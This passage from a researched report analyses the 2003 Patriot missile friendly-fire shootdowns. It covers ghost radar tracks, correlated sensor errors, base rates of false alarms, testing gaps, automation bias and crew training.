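The aircraft stays at the same height, but the ghost falls by about 3.5 kilometres in 25 seconds and covers ground faster than the aircraft. The ghost's speed is about 450 metres per second. It falls more steeply if the delay shrinks, which can happen as the pulses drift in time or the aircraft moves relative to the two radars. If the delay drops steadily to 0.05 milliseconds, the ghost ends about 15 kilometres up. Postol plotted a similar 25-second ghost beside the paths of two Iraqi short-range missiles, the Al Samoud and Al Fatah, and found a close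 match in height, speed and rate of descent.

The match depends on the geometry. If the same aircraft flew towards the radar with a constant delay, its ghost would climb. Postol limited his claim to certain aircraft heights and distances between radars, and he had to estimate the batteries' positions from a slide in an Army briefing. He also assumed that one Patriot radar could mistake another's pulses for its own. Radar designers can prevent this by giving each radar different frequencies or codes, but the Army keeps secret whether Patriot's designers had done so.

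If he is right, the conflicting accounts are easier to reconcile. Central Command could describe the track as White's aircraft because reflections from it produced the track, and Hawley could call the track false because nothing was flying at that position. The hypothesis might also help explain the hit. A ghost of this kind lies behind the real aircraft as seen from the radar, so a missile flying towards the ghost could pass near the aircraft. But no public account gives the distance between the track and White's aircraft.

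### Why the second report added so little

The operators treated the second battery's report as confirmation of the first, which would have been reasonable if the two batteries' errors had been unrelated. Suppose each battery shows a false missile 1 per cent of the time. If the errors are unrelated, both batteries will show one at once only 0.01 per cent of the time, so agreement between them is strong evidence of a real missile. But if one cause produces both errors, the second battery may show a false missile almost every time the first does, and its report adds almost no evidence.

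The batteries near Karbala used the same type of radar and the same classification software, and they were observing the same aircraft amid the same electronic clutter. If the software tended to mislabel an F/A-18 on a certain flight path, two batteries could easily make that mistake at the same time. Under Postol's hypothesis, their errors would be even more closely linked, because the ghost appears only when a second radar is illuminating the aircraft. More batteries watching the same piece of sky would then produce more ghosts.

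The command post's agreement was even weaker evidence. It had no radar of its own, so when it designated the track as a missile, it was largely repeating the first battery's report. The computer presumably calculated the launch and impact points on the display by extending the track's path backwards and forwards, so they were not separate evidence either. A false track that curved like a missile's would have produced equally precise points. The two batteries, the command post, the launch point and the impact point could therefore all have rested on a single observation.

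Postol's hypothesis has a problem in its simplest form, with one pulse from each radar, because the two batteries should then see the ghost in different places. If the second radar's pulse reaches the first radar 0.1 milliseconds late, the first radar's pulse reaches the second 0.1 milliseconds early, so the second radar's ghost would appear in front of the aircraft instead of behind it. Somebody comparing the two positions carefully should have noticed that they did not fit one missile. Either the interference was more complicated than this, or the system was poor at correlation, the process of deciding whether reports from different radars refer to the same object. John Pike, director of the think tank GlobalSecurity.org, told Riggs that every radar was reporting a separate track and that this confused the computer. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In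 Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists correlation among the software functions that the Army had improved since the war.

The next day, Echo Battery's display showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The crew had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire on their own, but they no longer trusted the system, so they held their fire. Riggs's sources believed these tracks were also friendly aircraft. Fifteen simultaneous missiles were harder to believe, particularly after the night before, than a single missile that had a plausible target and was corroborated by several batteries.

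Independent confirmation would have had to come from a different kind of sensor, such as the AWACS or the satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch. A false track has no launch for the satellites to detect. After the false engagement on the day of the Tornado loss, Space Command, which ran the satellites, confirmed that the track was spurious, but the battery had already fired. The U.S. Army's information paper also lists a failure to receive early warning of ballistic missiles over two of the networks that should have carried it. Riggs's sources mentioned "further corroboration" of a launch on the night of 2 April but did not identify where it came from. If it came from another Patriot radar, it was not independent evidence.

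## How did the war differ from what Patriot was designed and tested for?

The Army had built Patriot mainly to shoot down aircraft. In Iraq, the coalition used it against missiles, and almost all the aircraft in the sky were friendly.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which independently advises the US Secretary of Defense, thought Patriot was poorly suited to those conditions. Its task force on Patriot worked from August 2003 to June 2004 and heard from Army and Air Force investigators, Central Command and Raytheon. The full report is classified, and only a summary of about three pages is public.

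### What the Defense Science Board found

The task force judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". The coalition deployed up to 40 American batteries and 22 from four other countries, and they engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The task force counted eight of these engagements as successes, based on observations from other sensors, and rated the ninth a probable success. The Iraqi missiles were fairly slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had. But their short range made the crews' job harder, as did the coalition's aim of hitting them high up in case they carried chemical warheads.

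Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in the war. In April 2003 Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, asked in the Los Angeles Times why the batteries were shooting at aircraft at all, when any aircraft flying there had to be American or British. The crews thought they were shooting at missiles. A Pentagon official told UPI (2003) that operators could set the system not to target any aircraft, but this probably would not have saved the two that were shot down, because the software had labelled them as missiles.

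The task force often lacked the data to establish exactly what had gone wrong, but it identified several shortfalls. One was that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The task force was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it.

Mode 4 mattered in the loss of the Tornado, whose transponder did not reply. Its part in the loss of the F/A-18 is less certain. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on US policy for autonomous weapons, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that White's transponder was working and that the Patriot radar showed his aircraft as an aircraft. However, in the letter from the Raytheon lawsuit, the Navy commander raised the possibility that White had not switched the transponder on. If the battery fired at a ghost track, even a perfect reply from White's transponder would have identified his aircraft, not the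 track the crew were worried about.

The task force also criticised how the coalition's air defences shared information. It said the communication links, the means of matching tracks from different sensors and the overall design for sharing information were "simply not there", although people tended to assume that Patriot, AWACS aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships routinely exchanged data and agreed on which track was which. A battery could be "very much alone". Its closest connection was to battalion headquarters, and even that link was sometimes weak.

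The pilots faced the same fragmented system. White wrote in his last e-mail that he would change radio frequencies and air controllers 12 times on the way to a target, according to UPI. The National Research Council had warned in 1996 that each handover made an aircraft more vulnerable to friendly fire.

The task force also criticized Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software. The system was largely automatic, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The task force thought this would suit a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days of war, the batteries had nine ballistic missiles to engage among some 41,000 coalition flights, which the task force described as "a 4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy ratio".

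That ratio is rounded, since 41,000 divided by nine is about 4,560. It also leaves out six Iraqi missiles that, according to Boese, Patriot crews did not engage because of where they were going to land. With all 15 missiles, the ratio is about 2,700 to 1.

### Two aircraft in 41,000 flights

Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, so fatal mistakes were very rare as a share of flights, at one in 20,500. But they made up 2 of the 11 engagements that Hawley counted, or 18 per cent. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reports that Army investigators called that rate "unacceptable".

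The two figures differ so much because there were so few real targets. Suppose that F is the number of friendly flights, e is the chance that any one of them ends in a shootdown, and M is the number of real missiles that the batteries engage. The share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft is then:

F × e / (F × e + M)

For Iraq, F × e is 2 and M is 9, so the share is 2/11. The table uses the same error rate of one in 20,500 for some invented wars.

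| Case | Friendly flights | Real missiles engaged | Friendly aircraft shot down, on average | Share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 41,000 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| Heavy missile attack, equally busy sky | 41,000 | 900 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Heavy missile attack, few friendly flights | 4,100 | 900 | 0.2 | 0.02% |
| No enemy missiles | 41,000 | 0 | 2 | 100% |

Patriot is equally accurate in every row. A crew that always trusted the system would almost always be right in a heavy attack, when any hesitation could let a missile through, but would be wrong in nearly one engagement out of five in Iraq. More accurate software would have helped, but the crews also needed to know that a missile label was less likely to be correct in this war than in the one they had trained for.

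The 18 per cent figure depends on what counts as an engagement. In his 2018 book, Scharre counts 12 engagements, three of them (25 per cent) friendly fire, and Ding (2024) uses the same figures in *Machine Failing*, a study of software and military accidents. Their count includes the F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar, which does not belong in a count of Patriot's shots because the battery did not fire. There is a better case for adding the missile that a battery fired automatically at a ghost track about 12 hours before the Tornado was lost. That would also make three wrong engagements out of 12, although only two hit an aircraft.

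The rate of one in 20,500 is uncertain too, because it is based on only two events. If shootdowns happen independently, two in 41,000 flights is statistically compatible with a true rate between about one in 170,000 and one in 5,700. Flights are also a crude measure of exposure, because some never came near a battery and others passed several. The task force wrote that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. It did not explain how it reached that figure, but 41,000 flights multiplied by 60 batteries is about 2.5 million.

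The software must also have mislabelled objects more often than the batteries shot aircraft down, since crews sometimes held their fire. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Riggs recalls that some of the spurious missile tracks were friendly aircraft and others were nothing at all. Public accounts of the war mention at least 19 false missile tracks: the ghost that a battery fired at, the Tornado, the track that led to White's death, the second F/A-18 that night and the 15 tracks on Echo Battery's display the next day. Iraq launched about 15 missiles. Several batteries could have tracked the same real missile, so these totals do not give the odds that any one missile symbol on a display was false. Even so, false missile tracks seem to have been at least as common as real missiles.

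### When the real threat is close to zero

Patriot's record is worse for anti-radiation missiles alone. All nine correct engagements were of ballistic missiles, and the only publicly known engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile killed Main and Williams.

Anti-radiation missiles are normally carried by aircraft, and Central Command reported that no Iraqi aircraft took off during the war. Suppose, for illustration, that the software recognises 99 per cent of real anti-radiation missiles and mislabels one friendly flight in 10,000 as one. Over 41,000 flights, it would produce about four false labels. If Iraq fires one anti-radiation missile during the war, roughly one label in five will be correct. If there is a 1 per cent chance that Iraq fires one, about one label in 400 will be correct. Making the software ten times less likely to mislabel an aircraft would improve this only to about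 one in 40.

At odds of one in 400 that a target is a real missile, firing makes sense only if failing to stop a real missile would be about 400 times worse than shooting down a friendly aircraft. The two mistakes are not equally bad, because losing a radar could expose many troops to attack, but a factor of 400 is hard to justify.

Commanders did not have all this information on 23 March, but they could have made a rough estimate of the threat and revised it each day that no Iraqi aircraft flew. An American F-16 fired the only anti-radiation missile publicly known to have hit a Patriot radar, so even when Patriot correctly identified an anti-radiation missile, it was not necessarily an Iraqi attack.

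### Crowded radars

The number and arrangement of friendly radars were also unusual. According to Scharre, Patriot batteries normally spread out to cover an area. During the advance on Baghdad, they instead stood in a line from south to north along the main highway, which may have made their radars overlap and interfere with each other. If the batteries faced the same way, those at the back were presumably searching much of the same sky as those in front.

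Interference from a neighbouring radar could add tracks that a lone battery would never have produced. This was a separate problem from having too few real targets. The ratio of aircraft to missiles affected how often a label was correct, but it did not by itself change what the radar received. A crew that knew exactly how many Iraqi missiles to expect might still not know that a neighbouring radar could create a false missile track.

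The evidence that the line of batteries caused the ghost on 2 April is circumstantial. It fits Postol's hypothesis that the ghost came from a second Patriot radar, but the Army has not published the batteries' positions or the radar data.

### Criteria for every missile in the world

The RAF Board complained that Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because they covered many kinds of missile that Iraq was not known to have. Broad criteria make sense for a system that might be used in a war anywhere, provided that someone narrows them once the location is known.

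The Navy had a routine for doing this with Aegis, its automated air defence system for ships. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the training centre for Aegis crews, explained it to Scharre. Months before a deployment, a ship's officers and senior sailors write rules, called doctrine, for how the system should treat each kind of threat, taking account of the mission and the intelligence on the region. The captain approves the rules. When the ship arrives, the crew disable the weapons with a hardware switch, then turn the rules on to see whether anything in the local environment would have made the system fire.

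Scharre contrasts this with Patriot in 2003, whose operators chose from a handful of modes and relied on rules others had written years before. He may overstate the technical difference, since McCarthy thought a Patriot crew could have entered narrower criteria at the console. If so, the more important difference was that Aegis crews routinely adapted their rules to where they were going. A Patriot crew with launchers on standby could presumably have run a similar trial in Kuwait, watching what the system would have engaged as coalition aircraft came and went.

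### Warnings before the war

The Army had evidence as early as 1988, from a US military exercise called Green Flag, that Patriot endangered friendly aircraft. According to UPI, drawing on a thesis by the retired Marine major Jeffrey Chlebowski, the exercise simulated a battle with jammed radios and IFF. When friendly fighters strayed into zones reserved for missiles, Patriot batteries "fired on" them 50 per cent of the time. With IFF working again, the figure fell to 6 per cent.

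The 6 per cent cannot be compared directly with one in 20,500, because it applies only to aircraft that had strayed into a dangerous zone, not to all flights. It does show how much Patriot depended on IFF. Some mistakes remained even when IFF was available.

In the 1991 Gulf War, the near misses that Hawley heard about did not end in a shootdown. UPI credits "weapons hold", under which a battery could fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. That probably helped protect aircraft that the system recognised as aircraft. It would not have saved the Tornado, because the system mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, which a battery could still fire at in self-defence.

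The military tested Patriot and other air defence systems in crowded friendly airspace in August 1993. The National Research Council later called the results "disturbing" because attempts to use fighters and missiles in the same airspace had produced unacceptably high levels of simulated fratricide.

In 1995, simulation specialists at a workshop at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico suggested that waiting before firing might reduce fratricide. In their simulation, friendly aircraft left their expected flight paths for between 30 and 79 seconds while within Patriot's range, whereas every hostile aircraft did so for at least 90 seconds. If crews waited 60 seconds after acquiring a target, the likelihood of fratricide fell by 86 per cent and no additional hostile aircraft got through. The result depended on how the simulated pilots behaved, and it concerned aircraft rather than missiles.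 A 60-second wait would have been hard to apply to a track that the software classified as an anti-radiation missile, because the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only about a minute to decide whether to fire.

More warnings followed before the war. A spokesperson for Joint Forces Command told Boese that Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft twice during an exercise in March 2000, and that there were "simulated, unintended engagements of friendly forces" in April 2002, less than a year before the invasion. The spokesperson did not say whether the system had mistaken the aircraft for missiles or the crews had failed to identify them.

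These exercises gave the Army good reason to expect some friendly fire, but they do not show that it expected the particular error that killed Main and Williams. Scharre, however, writes that operational testing had shown that Patriot could misclassify an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and that the Army had neither corrected the problem nor included it in operator training.

This is the most damaging claim about what the Army knew, and the test report itself would help to verify it. Scharre does not describe the test or say how often the error occurred. Hawley writes more generally that operational tests after 1991 had produced "some of the same kinds of incidents". Scharre corresponded with Hawley about the shootdowns and wrote the preface to his 2017 paper, so the two accounts may not be independent. In his 2016 report, Scharre thought the misidentification of the Tornado might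 not have been preventable. But if the Army had already seen the error in testing, it had at least a chance to warn the crews.

The evidence that the IFF problem was known is better, because the Defense Science Board stated it directly. Ding attributes the lack of a fix to the way the Pentagon bought software. Under this approach, known as the waterfall model, officials set the requirements at the start, contractors built the system, and soldiers gave most of their feedback near the end, when major changes were difficult. This is plausible for Patriot's own software, but Mode 4 also relied on equipment in the aircraft. The RAF Board found that the battery's equipment for sending queries was working but the Tornado's transponder was not.

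### What the tests could have found

Testing before the war focused on whether Patriot could hit its targets. The Los Angeles Times reported that the newer PAC-3 missile had been through only four operational tests, which simulate some combat conditions. Two of seven PAC-3s destroyed their targets, one struck a glancing blow, and the other four missed or failed to launch. In the same tests, two of three older PAC-2s hit their targets, which were drone aircraft. These results gave little reason to expect Patriot's success against Iraqi missiles, and they did not measure the risk to friendly aircraft.

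The test equipment also limited what the tests could show. According to *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*, a 2004 assessment by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the testers had only one flight mission simulator, a device that feeds artificial targets to real Patriot hardware. They could therefore test only one battery at a time. Such a test could not show how several batteries and a command post might all mistake the same false track for a real missile, or how two radars might interfere with each other. Even a second simulator might not have shown the interference unless it reproduced the radars' actual signals.

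A year later, DOT&E was still asking for more simulators. In its 2005 entry, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, it wanted testers to load the system with realistic types and numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft", and recommended testing Patriot in joint exercises with many types of aircraft and sensors.

Just flying more aircraft past a battery would have been a poor way to find the problem. If one flight in 20,500 led to a shootdown, testers would need about 61,000 flights to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. A test with as many flights as the war would have about a 14 per cent chance of ending without a shootdown.

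Testers could have done much better by deliberately choosing dangerous cases, such as an aircraft descending towards the radar with its transponder switched off. Green Flag had already shown that errors appeared quickly when IFF was unavailable. The overall error rate was low because most flights did not combine a failed transponder with a missile-like descent, so a test of that combination might have needed only a few flights.

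### Does "distribution shift" describe what happened?

In machine learning, "distribution shift" means a difference between the conditions a system was designed and tested for and the conditions it is used in. Patriot's software applied criteria that people had written, while machine-learning systems learn theirs from examples. The term can still describe Patriot because both kinds of system can perform well in testing and badly in different conditions.

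It fits the scarcity of real missiles well. If software's accuracy stays fixed, a larger share of its alarms will be false when real targets become rarer, even if each aircraft and missile looks exactly as it did in testing. It also fits the line of radars well, if that caused the false track on 2 April, because the software would then have received signals that tests of a single battery did not include.

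The term fits the anti-radiation missile criteria less well. A Tornado with a failed transponder could have met those criteria on a test range in New Mexico as easily as in Kuwait. The war made the fault more dangerous by adding thousands of flights and live missiles, but the fault existed before the war and, if Scharre is right about the testing, was already known.

A distribution shift is a difference in conditions, and it can be known in advance. The coalition knew how many aircraft it planned to fly and where it was sending its batteries. American radars had suffered from interference in 1991, and soldiers had seen ghost tracks in Kuwait before the invasion, although Scharre calls the interference behind the war's ghost tracks "novel and unexpected". The ghost on 2 April was new because it moved convincingly like a ballistic missile and more than one battery reported it.

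Whether a situation was "unfamiliar" therefore depends on whose experience is meant. A friendly aircraft labelled as a missile was unfamiliar to the crew who shot down the Tornado because their training had not covered it, but the people who had tested the system may have seen it often.

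## Why did the crews not stop the launches?

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked in an e-mail how to establish vigilance "at the proper time". He described a Patriot crew's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The e-mail reached John Hawley at the Army Research Laboratory, with only three question marks added by the laboratory's director. Hawley replied that he knew what Vane meant: "They shot down a couple of aircraft they shouldn't have."

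Vane had read the official inquiries and was convinced that human performance was part of the problem. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, list his complaints about the operators: a "lack of vigilance", a "lack of cognizance" of what was on their displays and an "absolute trust in automation". He asked the laboratory to study human performance in the shootdowns, and the work became known as the Patriot Vigilance project.

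### The Army Research Laboratory's study

Hawley's team spent most of the summer and autumn of 2004 on the study. They read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed people around Fort Bliss who knew Patriot, and watched crews train and operate. They briefed Vane in October and wrote a series of reports between 2005 and 2007.

Vane wanted the team to explain how the air defence branch had got into a position where, as Hawley puts it, such incidents were "almost inevitable", not to review the two engagements again. The team's diagram of causes starts years before the war. Patriot's designers had automated many of the operators' tasks and expected the operators to "take care of" whatever the system could not handle. The designers paid little attention to what that would involve or whether a person could do it. Operational tests then showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks.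 The Army assumed that operators would compensate, but nobody tested whether they could. Meanwhile, the crews learned to trust the system, trained by drill, and operated the consoles with little experience. Hawley says this led to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking.

Unlike most outside writers, the team could read the classified inquiry reports. But this was a case study, so they could not measure how much each cause contributed. Their descriptions of the method do not mention interviews with the soldiers who fired. Before the study began, Vane already suspected too much trust in automation, and Hawley had been warning about it since 1992. Where the study agrees with the Army's board of inquiry, it adds little evidence, because the team worked partly from the board's papers.

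### Why the crews believed the symbol

The British inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to trust the system. Hawley puts this more strongly, saying they were to trust it "without question". Their training and written procedures did not cover the errors seen in testing, so the crews continued to believe that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

A crew who believed this would trust the symbol on the display to identify the object and, if it showed an anti-radiation missile, would more or less assume they could fire. The only check left to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was the IFF query, which they made.

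It is hard not to trust a system that usually works. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) cites research showing that the more reliable an automated system is, the more harm it does when it fails, because repeated success makes people complacent. People also check the underlying information less carefully when the computer offers them a decision. The paper also cites research showing that people can manage imperfect automation if someone has warned them what goes wrong and why.

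A useful warning for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have been that a fast jet descending towards the radar without a working transponder can look like an anti-radiation missile. General advice to be sceptical could have done harm, because it would have applied equally to real ballistic missiles, one of which the crew had engaged the day before.

The Army's board criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over "high-level judgment". According to Hawley and colleagues, the branch taught soldiers to fight an air battle much as it taught them to pack up, move and set up a battery. Soldiers can learn those jobs by practising a fixed order of steps, but in an air battle the next step depends on how the crew interpret what they last saw. Hawley and colleagues write that a trainee could meet the standard for every separate task and still be "clueless" about the battle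 as a whole.

Drills can also strengthen the habit of firing without checking whether a missile symbol is correct. If every symbol in training stands for a real missile, firing is always the right response, so crews get faster at it with practice, and checking only slows them down. The crew that shot down the Tornado may well have drilled this way, since their training had paid little attention to false alarms. Units assessed their crews mainly on drills, so crews who did well had reason to think they were ready for combat, but the Army's board called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

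### How much experience did the crews have?

Hawley and colleagues talked to experts on the system and estimated that an officer with no knowledge of Patriot could qualify as a tactical control officer in about eight months, half of it on the job. They estimated that an enlisted soldier could qualify as a tactical control assistant in about nine months, including a 19-week course. More than half of that course covered maintenance, which left less than ten weeks for training on the air battle.

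The team compared this with the preparation for two similar jobs. Israeli Patriot officers needed at least 31 months of training and unit experience, and had to work as assistants first. After their officer courses, they spent a year in the unit before they could join a crew that responded to real alerts. American air traffic controllers who handle aircraft between airports took 28 to 40 months to qualify, mostly as apprentices. Research on expertise suggests a person needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in a complex activity. At that pace, eight months comes to about 1,700 hours.

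Hawley and colleagues compared training time, not mistakes, and do not claim that the Israelis or the air traffic controllers trained for the right length of time. What the crews practised also matters, because a longer course of the same drills might only have taught them to fire faster.

Experience affects how much an operator can learn from a display. Hawley and Mares argue that marginally skilled operators cannot build an accurate picture of the battle, however good their equipment, because the system supplies data that people have to interpret. An experienced operator might recognise a returning aircraft from its height, course and place in the traffic, while a novice with the same data is more likely to depend on the symbol on the display. In Hawley's view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automated in practice.

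Hawley says the branch tended to put inexperienced people in both the battery's control station and the battalion command post. The people who could catch a battery's mistake might therefore have been no better prepared than its crew. Hawley also recalls that the Army reduced its crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War, when it was very confident in Patriot, and that its personnel system reassigned soldiers before they became proficient.

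Little is public about the soldiers on duty during either shootdown. FlightGlobal called the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado newly trained, but nobody has published their records or those of the crews near Karbala. Inexperience is therefore better established as a weakness of the whole branch than as a cause of either decision.

### Boredom and the last minute

People are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. In their 2005 report, Hawley and colleagues cite research showing that even highly motivated operators struggle to keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Designers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can fill it in without thinking about what they write.

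Neither crew seems to have missed an alarm, though. The crew that shot down the Tornado saw the symbol, queried the track and fired, and the operators near Karbala were reporting their track to one another. If poor vigilance played a part, it probably did so earlier. An operator who looked up only when the symbol appeared would have seen what looked like a missile coming towards them, without having spent the previous ten minutes watching an aircraft return and begin its descent. The battery was monitoring up to 50 tracks, so it would have been hard to follow each one closely, and the crew may have been busy rather than bored.

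Psychologists call this running picture situation awareness. Hawley's team define it as perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. For the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, that would have meant noticing a track descending towards them, understanding that it was one of a pair of aircraft returning to Ali Al Salem, and expecting it to level off. They noticed the track but did not know that the aircraft was one of a pair or that it was coming in to land.

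Operators who have only been monitoring a process have to rebuild their picture of it when something goes wrong. Research from the 1980s found that they notice the problem and act on it more slowly than people who have been doing the work themselves. Hawley interprets Vane's "one minute of panic" as the crew's scramble to catch up.

The crew may have had less than a minute to decide. The Ministry of Defence says they had about a minute, but Hawley wrote in 2007 that the timeline was less than 10 seconds. He does not explain the difference. He gives his figure as an example of how quickly crews must engage ballistic missiles, but the software had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile.

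The two figures may measure different things. If the crew had a minute and used only 10 seconds of it, they gave up most of the time in which the track might have changed. If they had only 10 seconds, hardly anyone could have rebuilt a picture of the air battle, and even a second IFF query would have been hard to fit in.

### What had Hawley predicted in 1992?

After the war, Hawley gave his 1992 working paper to the senior officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A few days later, Hawley saw a copy on the desk of a warrant officer, one of the inquiry's lead technical specialists. The warrant officer asked whether Hawley had really written it in 1992, and said that it "predicted everything that happened to Patriot during OIF [Operation Iraqi Freedom]".

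Hawley is the only source for this remark, and it is hard to check because he did not publish the 1992 version. The version he published with Mares and Giammanco in 2005 is a poor guide to the original, since it discusses the 2003 shootdowns and draws on research from the late 1990s. *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994) gives a better idea of what he thought at the time, because he did that work between October 1992 and September 1993.

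He named Patriot there as a weapon whose operators increasingly monitored a computer and stepped in when something abnormal happened. He warned that people in this role could lose track of the situation and, over time, lose their skills. They might then be too slow to notice a problem and decide what to do. He expected the problems caused by badly designed automation to be most obvious "during critical events and under high operating tempo conditions".

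In general terms, this describes the 2003 shootdowns well. The abnormal event was the software's error, and the operators did not notice it in time. But the warning was about how people behave around automation, and nobody could have predicted from it that Patriot would misclassify a descending jet as an anti-radiation missile. Hawley makes a similar distinction, writing that researchers in his field are very good at predicting what kinds of error will occur but very weak at predicting when or how often.

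He did not have a ready solution in the early 1990s either. He accepted that air defence needed automation because engagements were too fast to manage without it. He also thought operators had to stay continuously and meaningfully involved, but admitted that nobody knew how to achieve this without giving up some of automation's benefits or introducing new errors.

### What could a sceptical expert have known?

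Better training would have helped only if the operators had some evidence to base their doubts on. The table lists evidence that might have helped an experienced operator who knew that the software could mislabel an aircraft.

| Evidence | Did it come from outside the classification software? | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile symbol | No | On the display | On the display, with predicted launch and impact points |
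| IFF reply | Partly; the equipment was separate, but the software treated a missing reply as a sign of a missile | No Mode 4 reply, and no Mode 1 codes in the battery | Unclear; a ghost track could not have replied |
| Speed, height and course | Partly; the software used radar measurements too, but a person could interpret them differently | Probably available; no public account says whether the crew checked | Available, but the missiles launched before Echo Battery checked |
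| Other Patriot units | Mostly not; they used the same software, though they might know about nearby friendly aircraft | Available only by voice through another battery | A second battery and the command post agreed that it was a missile |
| Surveillance aircraft and satellites | Yes | No public account mentions any | An AWACS reportedly had White as friendly, but the crews did not know |
| Knowledge of the enemy and of friendly traffic | Yes | Pointed towards a friendly aircraft, but little of it had reached the crew | Intelligence predicted missile attacks in the area, but crews had also seen many false tracks |

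At the Tornado battery, the most useful evidence may have been the track itself. An expert could have applied a narrower test than the software's by checking whether the track's speed and height fit any missile Iraq might have had. They could also have asked where a missile would have come from, since anti-radiation missiles are normally launched from aircraft.

If the battery was already tracking the Tornado before its descent, the system had presumably given it a different label before classifying it as a missile, even though nothing had separated from it. An expert might have found that change suspicious. This is speculative because no public account gives the track's history.

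The coalition also had information suggesting that an Iraqi anti-radiation missile was unlikely, but nobody had given that information to the crew.

There was little evidence of this particular aircraft's identity. An expert might have had good reasons to doubt the symbol but no way to confirm that the aircraft was friendly, so they would have had to hold fire on doubt alone and wait for the flight path to change.

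The evidence near Karbala was more misleading. The crews' knowledge of the enemy and the information from other Patriot units both supported the missile symbol on the display. The track's speed would have helped an expert spot the error only if the track was White's aircraft and not a ghost, or false track.

The best evidence that the track was not a missile came from sensors whose data the crews could not see. The lack of a satellite warning would not have reassured anyone much, because the networks that carried such warnings were unreliable. The crews had seen ghost tracks before, which was a reason to give the symbol less weight, but they thought this track looked different.

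The tactical director also needed to know that the batteries were in automatic mode. Knowing this did not depend on identifying the track, and somebody in the battalion must have known it. If Hawley is right that the director had forgotten or never knew, this is the clearest case in either shootdown of people failing to use information they had.

Automation may have made that kind of misunderstanding more likely. Hawley and colleagues noted in 2005 that crews interact less when a computer does more of the work, and can be out of practice when they need to coordinate.

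### Could they have stopped the missiles after launch?

The Army's board thought the tactical director had enough evidence to end the F/A-18 engagement after the missiles launched. Hawley calls this "an obvious example of hindsight bias", the tendency, once an outcome is known, to overestimate how clear the signs were. The board's evidence is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether it included anything the director overlooked.

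If the Navy officials' timing is right, he had only about 10 seconds to realise that his order had caused a launch, decide to stop the missiles and get a hold-fire order to the battery.

Unless the director doubted the track, he had no reason to abort, because his display showed a ballistic missile about to hit Echo Battery. He may have been relieved that something was on its way to stop it. In the board's favour, he could tell that something had gone wrong without proving the track false, because he had not meant to order a launch.

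One way to test for hindsight bias is to give the same evidence to people who do not know the outcome. Alpha Battery's decision that night not to fire at the second F/A-18 comes close to such a test, and it supports the idea that a Patriot crew could recognize a false label. But Alpha's officers had more time and decided before a launch, so their decision is weak evidence of what the director could have done in the few seconds after one.

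Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have reduced the risk much in either case. He argues that Patriot's IFF problems left the crews very little time or information to override the computer's classification. This is persuasive about identifying the Tornado, since experience could not have fixed its broken transponder, but less so about the decision to fire. An expert who knew how the software went wrong could have waited without knowing what the aircraft was. Whether they would have dared to wait depends partly on whether they had a minute or 10 seconds to decide.

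Hawley's calls for better training may make his view seem further from Ding's than it is. In 2006 Hawley and colleagues wrote that it was "not clear that even well prepared" operators could judge when to trust the automation and when to doubt it. By 2017 Hawley was describing reliable supervisory control of a complex automated system as, in many respects, "an unreasonable performance expectation".

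The day after White's death, Echo Battery's crew distrusted the system enough not to fire at 15 supposed missiles, though they were no better trained than the day before. This suggests that a credible warning about false missile tracks could have made crews more cautious without years of extra training, although it does not prove that the same crew could have saved White.

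## Who or what was responsible?

The US military punished nobody for either shootdown. American Forces Press Service reported that nobody had faced charges or discipline over the Tornado, because investigators had found that the Patriot crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. When Central Command published its F/A-18 findings, a spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted".

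Both decisions concerned soldiers' conduct during the engagements. Researchers have since looked for causes in the system's complexity, the habits of the organisation that ran it and the way the Army bought its software.

### Did individuals break the rules?

There is little reason to blame the crew that shot down the Tornado. They queried the track, got no reply and fired at a target the rules allowed them to engage. To save the aircraft, they would have had to trust what they saw on radar over their training.

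The case against the tactical director who gave the order before the F/A-18 shootdown is more serious. It comes mostly from the Navy commander's letter of August 2003, which Raytheon cited in its defence against the White family's lawsuit and Stearns summarised in his ruling. The coalition air commander's special instructions required operators to "amplify" a track before firing, which meant calling up more data to check that it was an enemy. The director apparently did not do this. According to the letter, he and others at the command post also failed to notice that the target was evading, and failed to order the missiles to self-destruct. Separately, Central Command's investigators found that soldiers had broken the procedures for bringing launchers to launch status.

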